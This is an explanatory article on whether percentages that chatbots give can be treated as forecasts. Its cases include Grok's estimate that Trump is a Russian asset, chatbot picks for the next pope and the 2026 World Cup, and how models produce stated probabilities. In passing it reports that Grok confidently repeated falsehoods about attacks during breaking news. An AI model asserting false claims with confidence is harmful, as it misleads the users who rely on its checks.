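# Chatbot Probabilities Quoted as Forecasts

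## What makes a percentage a forecast?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is a program built on a language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more text. People ask chatbots how likely events are, such as a war next year, a candidate's victory or the extinction of humanity by AI. Chatbots often answer with a percentage, and some of these percentages later appear in news stories, social media posts and religious teaching, where they look much like a weather forecast's 70% chance of rain. Whether they should be read as forecasts depends on what the number is a probability of, and on whether anyone has compared earlier numbers from the same source with what happened.

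A *stated probability* is a percentage or set of odds that a chatbot writes in its answer. It is separate from the probabilities the model assigns internally to the words it might write next. A *forecast* is a probability for a defined future event, with a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Forecasters call the settling of a question under its rule its *resolution*. Many stated probabilities are not forecasts, usually because the question was too vague to have an answer.

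### The parts of a forecast

Suppose someone asks whether two countries will go to war, and the answer is 20%. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the online forecasting platform Metaculus, uses nearly this question as an example of a bad one. The guidelines credit Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting, with a test that the question struggles to pass. A clairvoyant who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. She could not do so for "war", because countries now rarely declare it, preferring to announce "special military operations", and it is unclear whether a naval blockade or an afternoon of shelling would count. The remedy is to ask something narrower. Instead of "Will the US decline as a world power?", Metaculus suggests asking whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual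 GDP rankings before 2050. That question will have an answer, though hardly anyone who worries about American decline is worrying about those rankings.

A forecast's deadline matters as much as its wording. Without a deadline, "Will they go to war?" can eventually be answered yes but never no. The probability also depends on the length of time covered. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 22% over 25 years, so two people who quote 1% and 22% for the same war may agree.

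Even carefully written questions sometimes can't be scored. Metaculus compares the resolution rule to a legal contract, but it still resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when one of its assumptions fails. Other questions resolve clearly but test nothing. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, give "Daily coinflip" as one example of a useless question. They gathered about 10,000 questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets to test language models, and kept 392.

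A percentage is a forecast if it comes with an event, a date and a rule for judging the outcome. To give it any weight, a reader also needs to know who made it and how that forecaster's earlier numbers turned out. A single forecast between 0% and 100% cannot be shown wrong, since events with a 20% chance still happen one time in five. Scoring therefore requires a long run of forecasts from one identifiable forecaster, recorded before the events. This is difficult for chatbots because "ChatGPT" is the name of a product whose underlying model the company replaces every few months, and one model's record under one set of instructions does not automatically apply to the next.

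### Future events, hidden facts and p-values

A probability can also describe something that is already true or false but hidden, such as whether a politician is compromised by a foreign power. People who asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether Donald Trump was a Russian asset were asking for this kind of probability. It expresses a degree of belief. There is nothing wrong with stating one, and intelligence agencies do so routinely. In 2002 American analysts judged that Iraq had active biological weapons programs, and after the 2003 invasion inspectors looked and found none. Most hidden facts never get such a test. A prediction that a court or an official inquiry will confirm the suspicion by a given date would be a proper forecast, but its probability may be quite different. Someone could be 70% sure that a politician is compromised and still put the chance of proof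 within five years at 5%.

People also confuse degrees of belief with confidence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference with a coin. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, because they have a sound basis for that estimate. Official reports blur the two. The American intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election attached "high confidence" (the CIA and the FBI) and "moderate confidence" (the National Security Agency) to the judgment that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Trump win, but gave no probability.

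A p-value is also a number between 0 and 1, but it measures how surprising some data would be if a particular explanation, usually chance alone, were correct. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which the American Statistical Association adopted, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Readers often take a p-value for the odds that a claim is false, but the statement warns that it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

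Suppose a woman claims that she can foresee coin tosses, and she calls six in a row correctly. Someone who was guessing would manage this one time in 64, so the p-value is about 0.016. This does not mean she has a 98% chance of having the ability, because that chance also depends on how common the ability is. If 1,000 people take the same test and exactly one of them can foresee tosses, that person passes, and so do about 16 of the 999 guessers. A person who passes therefore has roughly a 1 in 17 chance, or 6%, of having the ability. If none of the 1,000 people has it, the chance is zero, although the p-value for six correct calls is still 0.016.

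The p-value doesn't change because the calculation assumes that she is guessing. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call the common reading "completely backwards" because a probability calculated *from* an assumption cannot also be the probability *of* that assumption. Stark (2016), a statistician who commented on the association's statement, explains more plainly that when the p-value is small, either the explanation is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened. To choose between these, you need to know how plausible the gift was before the test, and you cannot learn that from six coin tosses. Similarly, when a chatbot gives a figure for how improbable a striking pattern would be by chance, that figure is not the probability that the pattern means anything, even if the arithmetic is right.

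### Keeping score

Forecasters have two main ways of checking a record, and they measure different things.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The *Brier score* takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. In its usual modern form it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty and complete error every time. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own version runs from 0 to 2.)

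Say a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events, and six of them happen. For each of the six the gap is 0.2, which squares to 0.04. For each of the four that did not happen the gap is 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The total is 0.24 + 2.56 = 2.80, and the average over ten events is 0.28. Here is how other answers to the same ten questions would have done:

| Stated probability for every event | Brier score | Gap between stated probability and frequency |
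|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 | 20 points |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 10 points |

An overconfident forecaster can do worse than one who admits ignorance. The forecaster who said 80% was right to expect that most of the events would happen, but still did worse than someone who said 50% every time.

A little algebra shows where the cost comes from. If events happen with frequency *p* and the forecaster always says *q*, the average score is

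*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and is 0.24 when *p* is 0.6. The second term penalizes inaccuracy. For the same *p*, it adds 0.04 for a forecast of 80% and 0.01 for a forecast of 50%. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best by stating an honest and accurate probability. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

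*Expected calibration error* extends the last column of the table to a forecaster who uses many different percentages. The forecasts are sorted into groups with similar probabilities (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and each group has a gap between its average stated probability and the share of its events that happened. The error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight, so a perfect score is zero.

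Ten events are far too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten events an 80% chance would see six or fewer of them happen about 12% of the time. That 12% is a p-value, not the probability that the forecaster is well calibrated.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling people anything useful. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster says 30% every day, which is the *base rate*, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. As long as it keeps raining at that rate, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. He says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are more useful, and his Brier score is better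 (0.09 against her 0.21). Brier observed in 1950 that the most useful forecasts are generally those near the extremes, provided the forecaster can support them.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on a test for language models by knowing only the base rate, the share of questions that resolve as yes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, and 40% of them resolved as yes. Anyone who knew that share in advance and answered 40% to every question would have had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. So a low calibration error means little until we know whether the forecaster also beat the base rate.

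### What stands behind the number

The chance of rain is a familiar percentage with a stricter meaning than most people suppose. The National Weather Service in the United States defines it as the likelihood of measurable precipitation at any given point in the forecast area during a specified period. McGill University explains in a guide that measurable means at least a hundredth of an inch, and that 60% does not mean rain over 60% of the area or for 60% of the time, two popular misreadings. The definition therefore fixes the event, the period and the rule for deciding whether it rained. The number itself starts from simulation. ECMWF (2025), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes an AI system that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to cover the range of possible weather. It has run since July 2025 beside the centre's older system, which works from the equations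 of physics. The share of the 51 forecasts that show rain, say 30, is a starting point for a probability. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre continually monitors its accuracy and publishes the results.

Election models take a similar approach with less data. Their makers average the polls, estimate from past elections how far polls tend to miss, and simulate the vote thousands of times. A candidate who wins 7,000 of 10,000 simulations is given a 70% chance. The event, the date and the rule for deciding the winner are very clear, but there are few past forecasts to check because a country chooses a president only every few years, whereas rain forecasts can be checked daily. Forecasts for the many smaller races provide some additional evidence.

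A *prediction market* derives a probability from trading, not from a model. It sells contracts that pay a fixed amount, say one dollar, if an event happens. Traders buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, so a price of 35 cents implies a probability of about 35%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and Nel notes that Kalshi has a legally binding rule for who gets paid. When hardly anyone trades, the price has much less support as a forecast. Thinly traded markets also tend to be about their creators' private affairs, which is why Karkar and Chopra excluded them from their collection.

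A chatbot that gives a percentage may have searched the news, repeated a market price, or written a plausible figure without calculating anything. Someone who sees only a screenshot usually cannot tell which. Researchers who test language models supply details that ordinary users leave out. Nel gave each model the exact question with its resolution criteria, asked for a number from 0 to 100, and scored the answers. A person who types "will there be a world war?" gives no date and no rule for deciding the answer, and nobody will score the reply.

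The lack of a formula behind a chatbot's number is not reason alone to dismiss it. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed American programs in which weather forecasters gave probabilities by judgment, and concluded that they could do so reliably. These forecasters were an early counterexample to the views of the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought probabilities worthless unless they rested on large amounts of reliable data, and the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of uncertain matters, "We simply do not know."

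World politics is a harder case, and the best evidence there comes from Friedman and colleagues. They studied 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Nearly all of these forecasts were judgments made without a formula. The researchers rounded the numbers to match the vaguer phrases that intelligence analysts use, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, which shows that the finer distinctions contained useful information.

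Vague words have also done damage. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote of "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement.

A subjective probability can be a real forecast, and even its second digit can be informative, if whoever made it has a scored record. Each forecaster in the study by Friedman and colleagues had made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year, on questions that judges could settle. A chatbot can also build a record, but only for the kinds of question on which someone has scored it. Karkar and Chopra found that language models' forecasting ability varies sharply by subject.

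## How do chatbot percentages reach the news, social media and sermons?

On March 4, 2025, Donald Trump addressed a joint session of Congress. Within about a day, American news sites were reporting that Grok had estimated a 75–85% likelihood that he was a "Putin-compromised asset". They got the figure from EJ Montini, an opinion columnist at the *Arizona Republic*. Several quoted his column at length, so the question and Grok's answer can be compared with the versions that later reached readers.

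### From prompt to forum post

*Elon Musk's AI Chatbot* (2025), a post on the liberal American blog Crooks and Liars, quotes the question in full. The user asked Grok for "the likelihood from 1-100 that Trump is a Putin-compromised asset", using all public information from 1980 on. The user also told Grok to use Trump's "failure to ever say anything negative about Putin" when he had no trouble attacking allies. The prompt therefore supplied evidence along with the question and treated it as established.

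Grok's answer cited remarks by Trump's sons about Russian money, leaked Kremlin documents that the *Guardian* had reported on in 2021, and Trump's "unwavering refusal to criticize Putin", which had come from the prompt. Grok then estimated 75–85%, leaning toward the higher end, "adjusting for uncertainty and alternative explanations". The alternatives it mentioned were that Trump shared Putin's ideology or was naive.

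It is tempting to blame the loaded question for the high number, but a check by reporters suggests otherwise. Newsweek's *Elon Musk's Chatbot Says There's a Strong Chance Trump Is Russian Asset* describes how they put Montini's question to Grok several times on the Wednesday after the speech. The answers were similar, though the top of the range once reached 90%. They also tried a plain version, according to a longer extract in Reluctant Rebel's *There's a Strong Chance Trump Is 'Russian Asset'* (2025), a blog post. Asked simply whether the president was "a Russian asset", Grok answered 85 out of 100. So it could produce a high figure without the leading clause, at least on that day. (How wording moves a chatbot's answer is a larger subject.)

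A bigger problem is that nobody in this chain defined "compromised asset", so it is unclear what the 75–85% was a probability of. Grok's answer included a "useful idiot" scenario, in which Trump's ego and debts make him "unwittingly pliable". On that reading, he could be an asset without having agreed to anything or even noticed. *Elon's Grok Chatbot Calculates Probability That Trump Is a Russian Asset*, Al-Sibai's article for the technology site Futurism, also quotes Grok's caveat that no "smoking gun" proved direct control.

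The retellings used stronger words. Newsweek reported that Grok had found a 75% to 85% chance that Trump was "a Russian spy". Al-Sibai described it as the chance that he was in Putin's pocket. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot estimates '75-85% likelihood Trump is a Putin-compromised asset'* has the correct phrase in its headline, but its text says the president "more or less works for Putin". The number should have changed with the wording, but it stayed the same. Every Russian spy is compromised, but many compromised people are not spies, so the chance that Trump is a spy must be lower than the chance that he is compromised in Grok's loose sense, and it could be much lower. If 70 points of an 80% estimate were for a useful idiot and 10 for a knowing agent, the figure for "spy" would be 10%. Grok gave no such breakdown, so nobody can say what the figure for "spy" should have been.

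A second version of the story begins with Ed Krassenstein, a political commentator with a large following on X, the social network where Grok is available. The website Sea and Job reports that he shared a conversation in which he asked Grok nearly the same question as Montini, but more smoothly worded. Grok answered 75–90%, "leaning toward the higher end (around 85-90%)", and added that this was "a probabilistic judgment, not a verdict". The article summarizes the exchange as "an 85-90% likelihood", omitting the lower part of the range, although it gives the full range two paragraphs later. The article is weak evidence of what Krassenstein posted, since it also calls Trump a "former" president when he was in his second month back in office. It also doesn't establish whether Krassenstein or Montini asked first, though Al-Sibai credits Montini with the prompt.

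Newsweek's opening sentence similarly gave only the other end of the range, "at least a 75 percent chance". Grok had estimated 75% to 85%, but "at least 75%" is also true of 99%. The full range appeared later in the article. On an investors' forum run by the Motley Fool, a user pasted the opening sentence to start a thread called *Musks Grok has interesting take*. The post includes no question, upper limit or caveat. The first reply begins "How could it not?" and came from someone who had thought so since Trump's first term.

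| Retelling | Question | Figure | Doubts passed on | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea and Job | a different wording | 85–90%, then 75–90% | "not a verdict" | none |
| Crooks and Liars | in full | 75–85% | uncertainty and other explanations | Grok 3, in passing |
| Raw Story | in full | 75–85% | Montini's doubts about the technology | none |
| Al-Sibai | mostly paraphrased | 75–85% | uncertainty, other explanations, no "smoking gun" | none |
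| Newsweek | in full | "at least" 75%, then 75–85% | Musk's warning of "some imperfections" | "latest version" |
| Reluctant Rebel | in full | 75–85%, once up to 90% | "not proof beyond a reasonable doubt" | none |
| *Musks Grok has interesting take* | none | "at least" 75% | none | none |

Some writers kept Grok's hedges. Crooks and Liars was plainly delighted by the answer but still quoted the clause about uncertainty in full. Raw Story quoted the same sentence from "I estimate" onward, which cut the clause off. But more was lost because Grok's doubts came near the end of a long answer, while journalists put the number in the headline or the first line. People who share a story tend to copy the top of it, so they pass on the number without the doubts, though no one decided to remove them.

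Headlines can also omit the chatbot. Newsweek's began with "Elon Musk's Chatbot Says". Reluctant Rebel uses only the rest of that headline as a title, "There's a Strong Chance Trump Is 'Russian Asset'", and first mentions Grok on the line below. The blogger then asks what we should do with traitors, which makes sense only if the matter is settled.

Hardly anyone recorded which model had answered. Crooks and Liars mentions Grok 3, but only because Musk had called it "maximally truth-seeking". The stories also leave out whether Grok had searched the web before answering and which mode it was running in. Someone trying to repeat the experiment a few months later would have known only the product's name and, if they found the right article, the question.

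### Asking again, and asking other chatbots

Newsweek's reporters got similar answers from Grok several times. This shows that Grok's figure was consistent across conversations, but the figure could still be wrong.

Putting the question to different chatbots is a better check, and Tech Issues Today's *Is Donald Trump a Putin-compromised asset?* did this with Montini's exact wording. ChatGPT gave 60–85%, DeepSeek gave 40%, and Meta AI eventually gave 80–85%. Claude gave no number, on the grounds that the topic was too speculative without classified information, and Gemini declined to discuss politics. The answers ranged from 40% to 85%, but a reader who saw only Grok's "75–85%" would reasonably have assumed that the uncertainty spanned about ten points.

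Meta AI's first answer mirrored the published story about Grok, and the chatbot gave its own estimate only when the writer, Hillary Keverenge, asked for an independent analysis. A chatbot that can search the web may find another chatbot's published number and repeat it, making the two appear to agree. Keverenge found the similar reasoning in the answers reassuring, but also wondered about an "echo chamber". Her own estimate was 60–65%. Nothing has happened that shows whether she, Grok or DeepSeek was nearest, and it is hard to think of an event that could.

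Much of the story's appeal was unrelated to accuracy. Musk was working for Trump at the time, and his own chatbot had called Trump compromised. "No takey backsies, MAGA", wrote Crooks and Liars. Al-Sibai found it "hilariously ironic". Grok's answer isn't more credible for going against its owner's interests, though these reactions seem to assume it is. A confession is persuasive because the person confessing knows the facts and has a reason to hide them, while Grok had only public sources and no stake in the matter. The answer does suggest that xAI had not managed to stop Grok from giving answers that could hurt Trump, although Al-Sibai reports that someone at the company had apparently told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation.

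Musk had encouraged people to treat Grok's opinions as news. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a screenshot he posted in which Grok 3 called the technology publication *The Information* "garbage". Asking Grok to check claims has since become routine on X. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of users a day do this with claims they have seen there. It advises against doing so during breaking news because Grok has confidently repeated falsehoods about attacks and air strikes. These questions are mostly about what has already happened, but people who are used to asking "@grok is this true?" will not find it odd to ask how likely something is and share the answer.

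### "We asked AI"

Montini was making a political point, but many other stories exist only because a reporter typed a question into a chatbot. Outlets have asked chatbots for the odds and death toll of a third world war, the winner of an election, the next pope and the champions of nearly every sport. We eventually learn who won an election, conclave or tournament, so those answers can be checked, unlike the one in the Grok story.

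Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025. Two weeks later, on the eve of the conclave to choose his successor, Desmarais (2025), in *Who will be the next pope?*, put the question to five chatbots for Euronews. Grok-2 gave Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, a 31% chance, and Gemini gave him up to 30%. ChatGPT preferred Luis Antonio Tagle of the Philippines, at around 35%. All three warned first that conclaves are unpredictable and that the winner might not be on their lists. DeepSeek and Claude answered that Francis was still pope, because their training data ended before his death. (Desmarais calls the second of these models Claude 3.5 Sonnet near the top of the article and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the bottom.)

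The cardinals elected Robert Prevost, now Leo XIV. That result alone doesn't show that the percentages were wrong. Grok-2 gave its leading candidate 31% and Tagle 22%, which left 47% for everybody else. A candidate with a 31% chance will probably lose. The headline was misleading because it promised "who they predicted will be elected", when none of the three chatbots gave any candidate a better than even chance. A stronger criticism is that Desmarais's article names 14 possible popes, including outsiders from Malta, Hungary and the Central African Republic, but not Prevost.

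Grok-2 cited Polymarket, a prediction market, for Tagle's 22%, so readers who thought that number was Grok's own analysis of the College of Cardinals were looking at a betting price. The Greek news site Proto Thema reported Polymarket prices of 28% for Parolin and 25% for Tagle, and remarked that nobody needed ChatGPT to see that the two were close. Market prices move by the hour, which could easily explain the three-point difference between the two figures for Tagle.

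AFP's *Asked to predict the next pope, AI bots hedge bets* (2025) handled the same material quite differently. The news agency asked four chatbots and made their caution the main point of the story, starting with the headline. It quoted ChatGPT's disclaimer that its choice of Tagle was "not a prediction in the crystal ball sense", and it reported that the chatbot from Mistral, a French company, had refused to guess. The article gives no percentages. When the doubt is in the headline, people who copy only the top of a story still repeat it, and Catholic Online kept it in its retelling, *Even AI Can't Predict the Next Pope*.

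After the cardinals elected Prevost pope, attention went to whoever had been right. Scientific American's *The Math That Predicted the New Pope* describes how researchers mapped the connections between cardinals, such as who had ordained whom and who had worked together, and ranked them on three measures of influence. Prevost, whom most analysts considered an underdog, came first on one of them, but a ranking by influence is not a probability of election. In *AI predicted the next pope. Did it get it right?*, Reardon (2025) reported for *Science* that another research group's algorithm, which analyzed the cardinals' ideological positions, had pointed to Parolin. If the cardinals had chosen him, the second group would presumably have received the more favorable coverage.

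Elections have produced fewer chatbot forecasts that can be checked. In October 2024 Newsweek asked ChatGPT who would win the American presidency, and it gave an answer that could not be proved wrong, saying that the outcome was difficult to predict and the race "very competitive". Asia Business Daily's *Will Trump Win the US Presidential Election?* repeated this answer and summed it up in the headline as "Well...". Indian broadcaster NDTV's *Who Will Win US Election 2024?* (2024) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT played "AI Nostradamus" and predicted possible social unrest and unexpected candidates, though Trump, one of the two expected candidates, won. The headline called these "stunning predictions", but they were what one would expect from a program told to write like a sixteenth-century astrologer.

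### Spain, at five to one against

Chatbot forecasts had their best result so far at the 2026 World Cup. Days into the tournament, Paul (2026), in *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?*, asked four chatbots which team had the "maximum probability" of winning, and all four named Spain. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to predict the 2026 World Cup* (2026), the latest in a series that had already covered the Super Bowl and college basketball, reported that all three chatbots picked Spain. Spain beat Argentina in extra time in the final on July 19 (FIFA, 2026).

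Paul's four chatbots were right, but only one, Microsoft's Copilot, gave a figure. Copilot explained that its 16–17% came from betting markets and from simulations by Opta, a sports data company, in which Spain won 16.1% of the time. The summary at the top of the article credits the figure to AI models in general: "AI models gave Spain around a 16-17% chance".

Gemini's answer, printed in a Tom's Guide article, had Spain winning just over 16% of Opta's simulations, or odds of about five to one against, with France close behind. Together the two teams had at most about one chance in three, so it was much more likely that neither would win. The article nevertheless said the chatbots had made clear "the odds are most definitely in their favor", and concluded that everyone should look forward to a win for either Spain or France. Perplexity ended its answer with "my best guess, not a certainty",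 which was much more accurate than the article's account.

It also matters how many such articles there were. Sify's *How does AI predict World Cup winners* describes one from the financial news site MarketWatch, in which the same chatbots gave different answers:

| Chatbot | Paul | Tom's Guide | MarketWatch, as described by Sify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Spain | Spain | Argentina |
| Gemini | Spain | Spain | Netherlands |
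| Claude | Spain | not asked | France |
| Perplexity | not asked | Spain | Spain |
| Copilot | Spain | not asked | not asked |

"ChatGPT predicted the World Cup winner" is true but means little, because ChatGPT named at least two different winners to different people. If Argentina had won the final, someone could have written that ChatGPT had predicted it. The same goes for Claude if France had won, and for Gemini if the Netherlands had. Some of this variation could come from different dates, questions or model versions. But when the technology site Decrypt gave seven models identical information about the teams and the draw, four picked Spain and three picked Argentina, according to Digital Today.

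Reporters sometimes present the chatbot as neutral. In *We asked AI to predict the 2026 World Cup*, the British website JOE said it used ChatGPT "to eliminate all bias", and that ChatGPT had "crunched the numbers". ChatGPT may have run calculations, but when chatbots rely on the bookmakers' favorites, their forecasts include any biases the bookmakers and their customers have, and readers can no longer see that the information came from betting.

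A few people did check chatbot predictions against results. In *Using AI to predict the outcome of World Cup games*, Belshaw compared five AI models with a human and a simple rule based on FIFA's world rankings, over the 72 group-stage matches. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 47 results right. The ranking rule got 45, beating two of the models, and the human got 40, level with GPT-5.5. The gap between first and last was small enough to be luck (Belshaw had a chatbot do the test, and the p-value was about 0.23). His conclusion was to "just look at the FIFA rankings".

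Belshaw counted correct picks, so his table cannot show whether a 70% forecast from one of these models is reliable. Testing that requires collecting probabilities before each match. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) did so for all 104 matches in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. Before every match, each of four models searched for evidence, gave a probability for each possible result (a win for either team or a draw) and placed a virtual bet of $100. The researchers recorded which models they used, including GPT-5.5's reasoning setting. A "we asked AI" story would need roughly this much information for readers to check it, though it would probably interest few of them until the tournament was over.

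### The end of humanity

Readers can check a World Cup forecast within weeks, but they can't do that with *p(doom)*, the field's term for a person's or a model's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In 2024, forum posts presented Claude's estimate of existential risk, 30–50%. "Existential risk" usually covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so the number depends heavily on which outcome the question covered and by what date. The range is also wide, and anyone who retells it as "up to 50%" or "at least 30%" will be making the same change that Newsweek made to Grok's.

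News stories in September 2026 reported chatbots' answers to a slightly different question, *how* AI could end humanity. A chatbot can answer that by ranking dangers without giving the probability of any of them. The top-ranked danger might be the most likely way for AI to end humanity and still be very unlikely. The pope stories had a milder form of this weakness, since readers can easily confuse "most likely candidate" with "likely to be elected" even when a percentage is given.

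### Prophecy and the pulpit

No known record shows a preacher quoting a chatbot's percentage for a future event in a sermon. This is poor evidence about how often it happens, because few congregations transcribe sermons. Surveys of clergy don't settle the question, because they measure whether ministers use AI to prepare sermons, and those who do may only want an outline or a better opening. Churches have also heard a figure of "more than 10%" for the danger from AI, but that was a human estimate from a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

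The documented religious cases are not quite forecasts. One blogger used ChatGPT to produce p-values for a "rapture code", referring to the moment when many evangelical Christians believe Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. Even a correctly calculated p-value is misleading if someone chose the pattern after looking at the data. A person who searches through 1,000 possible patterns should expect to find about one with a p-value of 0.001 or lower by luck. If he then gives ChatGPT only that pattern, its calculation will not account for the 999 failures.

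A prophecy podcast has consulted Grok about the timing of the rapture. The answer could become a forecast if it includes a date. A pastor has asked ChatGPT which religion is most likely to be true. Adding a date would not make that answer a forecast, because the question is about a hidden fact, like the one about Trump, and is even less likely to be settled.

Christians cited impressive odds in religious arguments long before chatbots existed. Peter Stoner, an American professor of mathematics and astronomy, published the best-known example in *Science Speaks*, a 1950s book that preachers still quote. He calculated a one in 10¹⁷ chance that anyone who had ever lived would fulfill eight Old Testament prophecies about the Messiah by accident. He compared this to covering Texas two feet deep in silver dollars, marking one, and having a blindfolded man pick it on his first try.

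Stoner and his students estimated what fraction of men would fulfill each of eight prophecies. They supposed, for instance, that one man in 10,000 had died by crucifixion. Stoner multiplied the eight estimates to get about one in 10²⁸, then allowed for the roughly 88 billion people who had lived since the prophecies.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the prophecies are independent, and they are not. Two of the eight are the betrayal for thirty pieces of silver and the use of that money to buy a potter's field, which Stoner took from neighboring verses of Zechariah. The calculation also assumes that the Gospel writers, who knew the prophecies well, did not shape their accounts to match. If they did, the odds of an accidental match are irrelevant, however small. But Stoner printed his eight estimates with his reasons for them, so a skeptical reader can dispute each one.

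## Where does the percentage come from?

A chatbot can show its working, as Stoner did, but it produces both the working and the final percentage one piece of text at a time. Unless it runs a program, no separate part of it calculates the probability.

### From text prediction to "15%"

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The number 15 is often a single token. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. In the first stage of training, a company feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives. If the text ends with "The chance of war next year is about", the model favors the numbers that people tend to write after such words.

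The company then trains the model to behave like an assistant. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, software can grade the answers instead. Raters can tell whether an estimate sounds sensible, but they can't tell whether 15% is a good forecast for a war by 2040. (Some developers do train models on forecasting questions that have since resolved.)

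Many chatbots write out reasoning before answering, and some search the web. Both steps add text for the model to continue. If the model has just multiplied three numbers in its reasoning to get 0.15, or a search result contains "15%", the token "15" becomes much more likely.

Finally, the program picks a token, usually at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. Suppose the text so far ends with "I would put it at about", and the model gives "10" a probability of 30%, "15" a probability of 25% and "20" a probability of 20%, with the rest spread over other tokens. One user may see 15% and the next 10%, though nothing about the world or the model has changed.

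### Word probabilities and stated probabilities

In that example, the model gave the token "15" a probability of 25%. This is the chance that the chatbot writes "15", not an estimate of the chance of war. The 15% is the stated probability, which researchers often call *verbalized confidence*.

Researchers with access to the internal probabilities can turn them into a forecast. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to answer forecasting questions with only "yes" or "no", and compared the probabilities of those two tokens. If "yes" has 12% and "no" has 68%, the forecast is 12/(12 + 68), or 15%. Another method uses digits. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model begins a score with "0." and the researchers average over all ten digits that could follow, counting each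 as the middle of its range. If the model gives 60% to the digit 1, 30% to 2 and 10% to 3, the result is

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.20.

A chatbot that wrote only the most likely digit would have given a number starting with 0.1, and the user would not have seen that the model also gave weight to higher numbers.

It is not clear which kind of number is more reliable. Most of the research concerns quiz questions, where the stated probability is the model's confidence in its own answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews the early results, which conflict. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers was a better guide than stated confidence.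 The review also found that which measure does better can depend on how they are compared, even for identical answers. On a multiple-choice test, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found stated confidence and token probabilities about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.56, against 0.43 for token probabilities.

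*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced how a stated confidence forms inside the model. The model gathers information from its answer, stores it just after the answer ends, and retrieves it when it writes the number. The stored signal helped explain the stated number even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, so the number reflects more than how fluently the answer came out. But *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signal behind the stated confidence was almost unrelated to the one that best tracked whether an answer was right. Both findings can be true, because a stated number can reflect some real self-assessment while missing better information elsewhere in the model.

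### Base rates, borrowed estimates and guesses

A chatbot can build a probability from a base rate, from an estimate someone else has published, or from assumptions it makes up while answering. Most long answers mix these. For example, the AI Roundtable, a website from Opper that puts one question to many models, asked for the probability of a war with at least 100 million direct or indirect casualties by the end of the century. The models chose from a list of ranges, and 22 of the 50 votes went to 4–8%.

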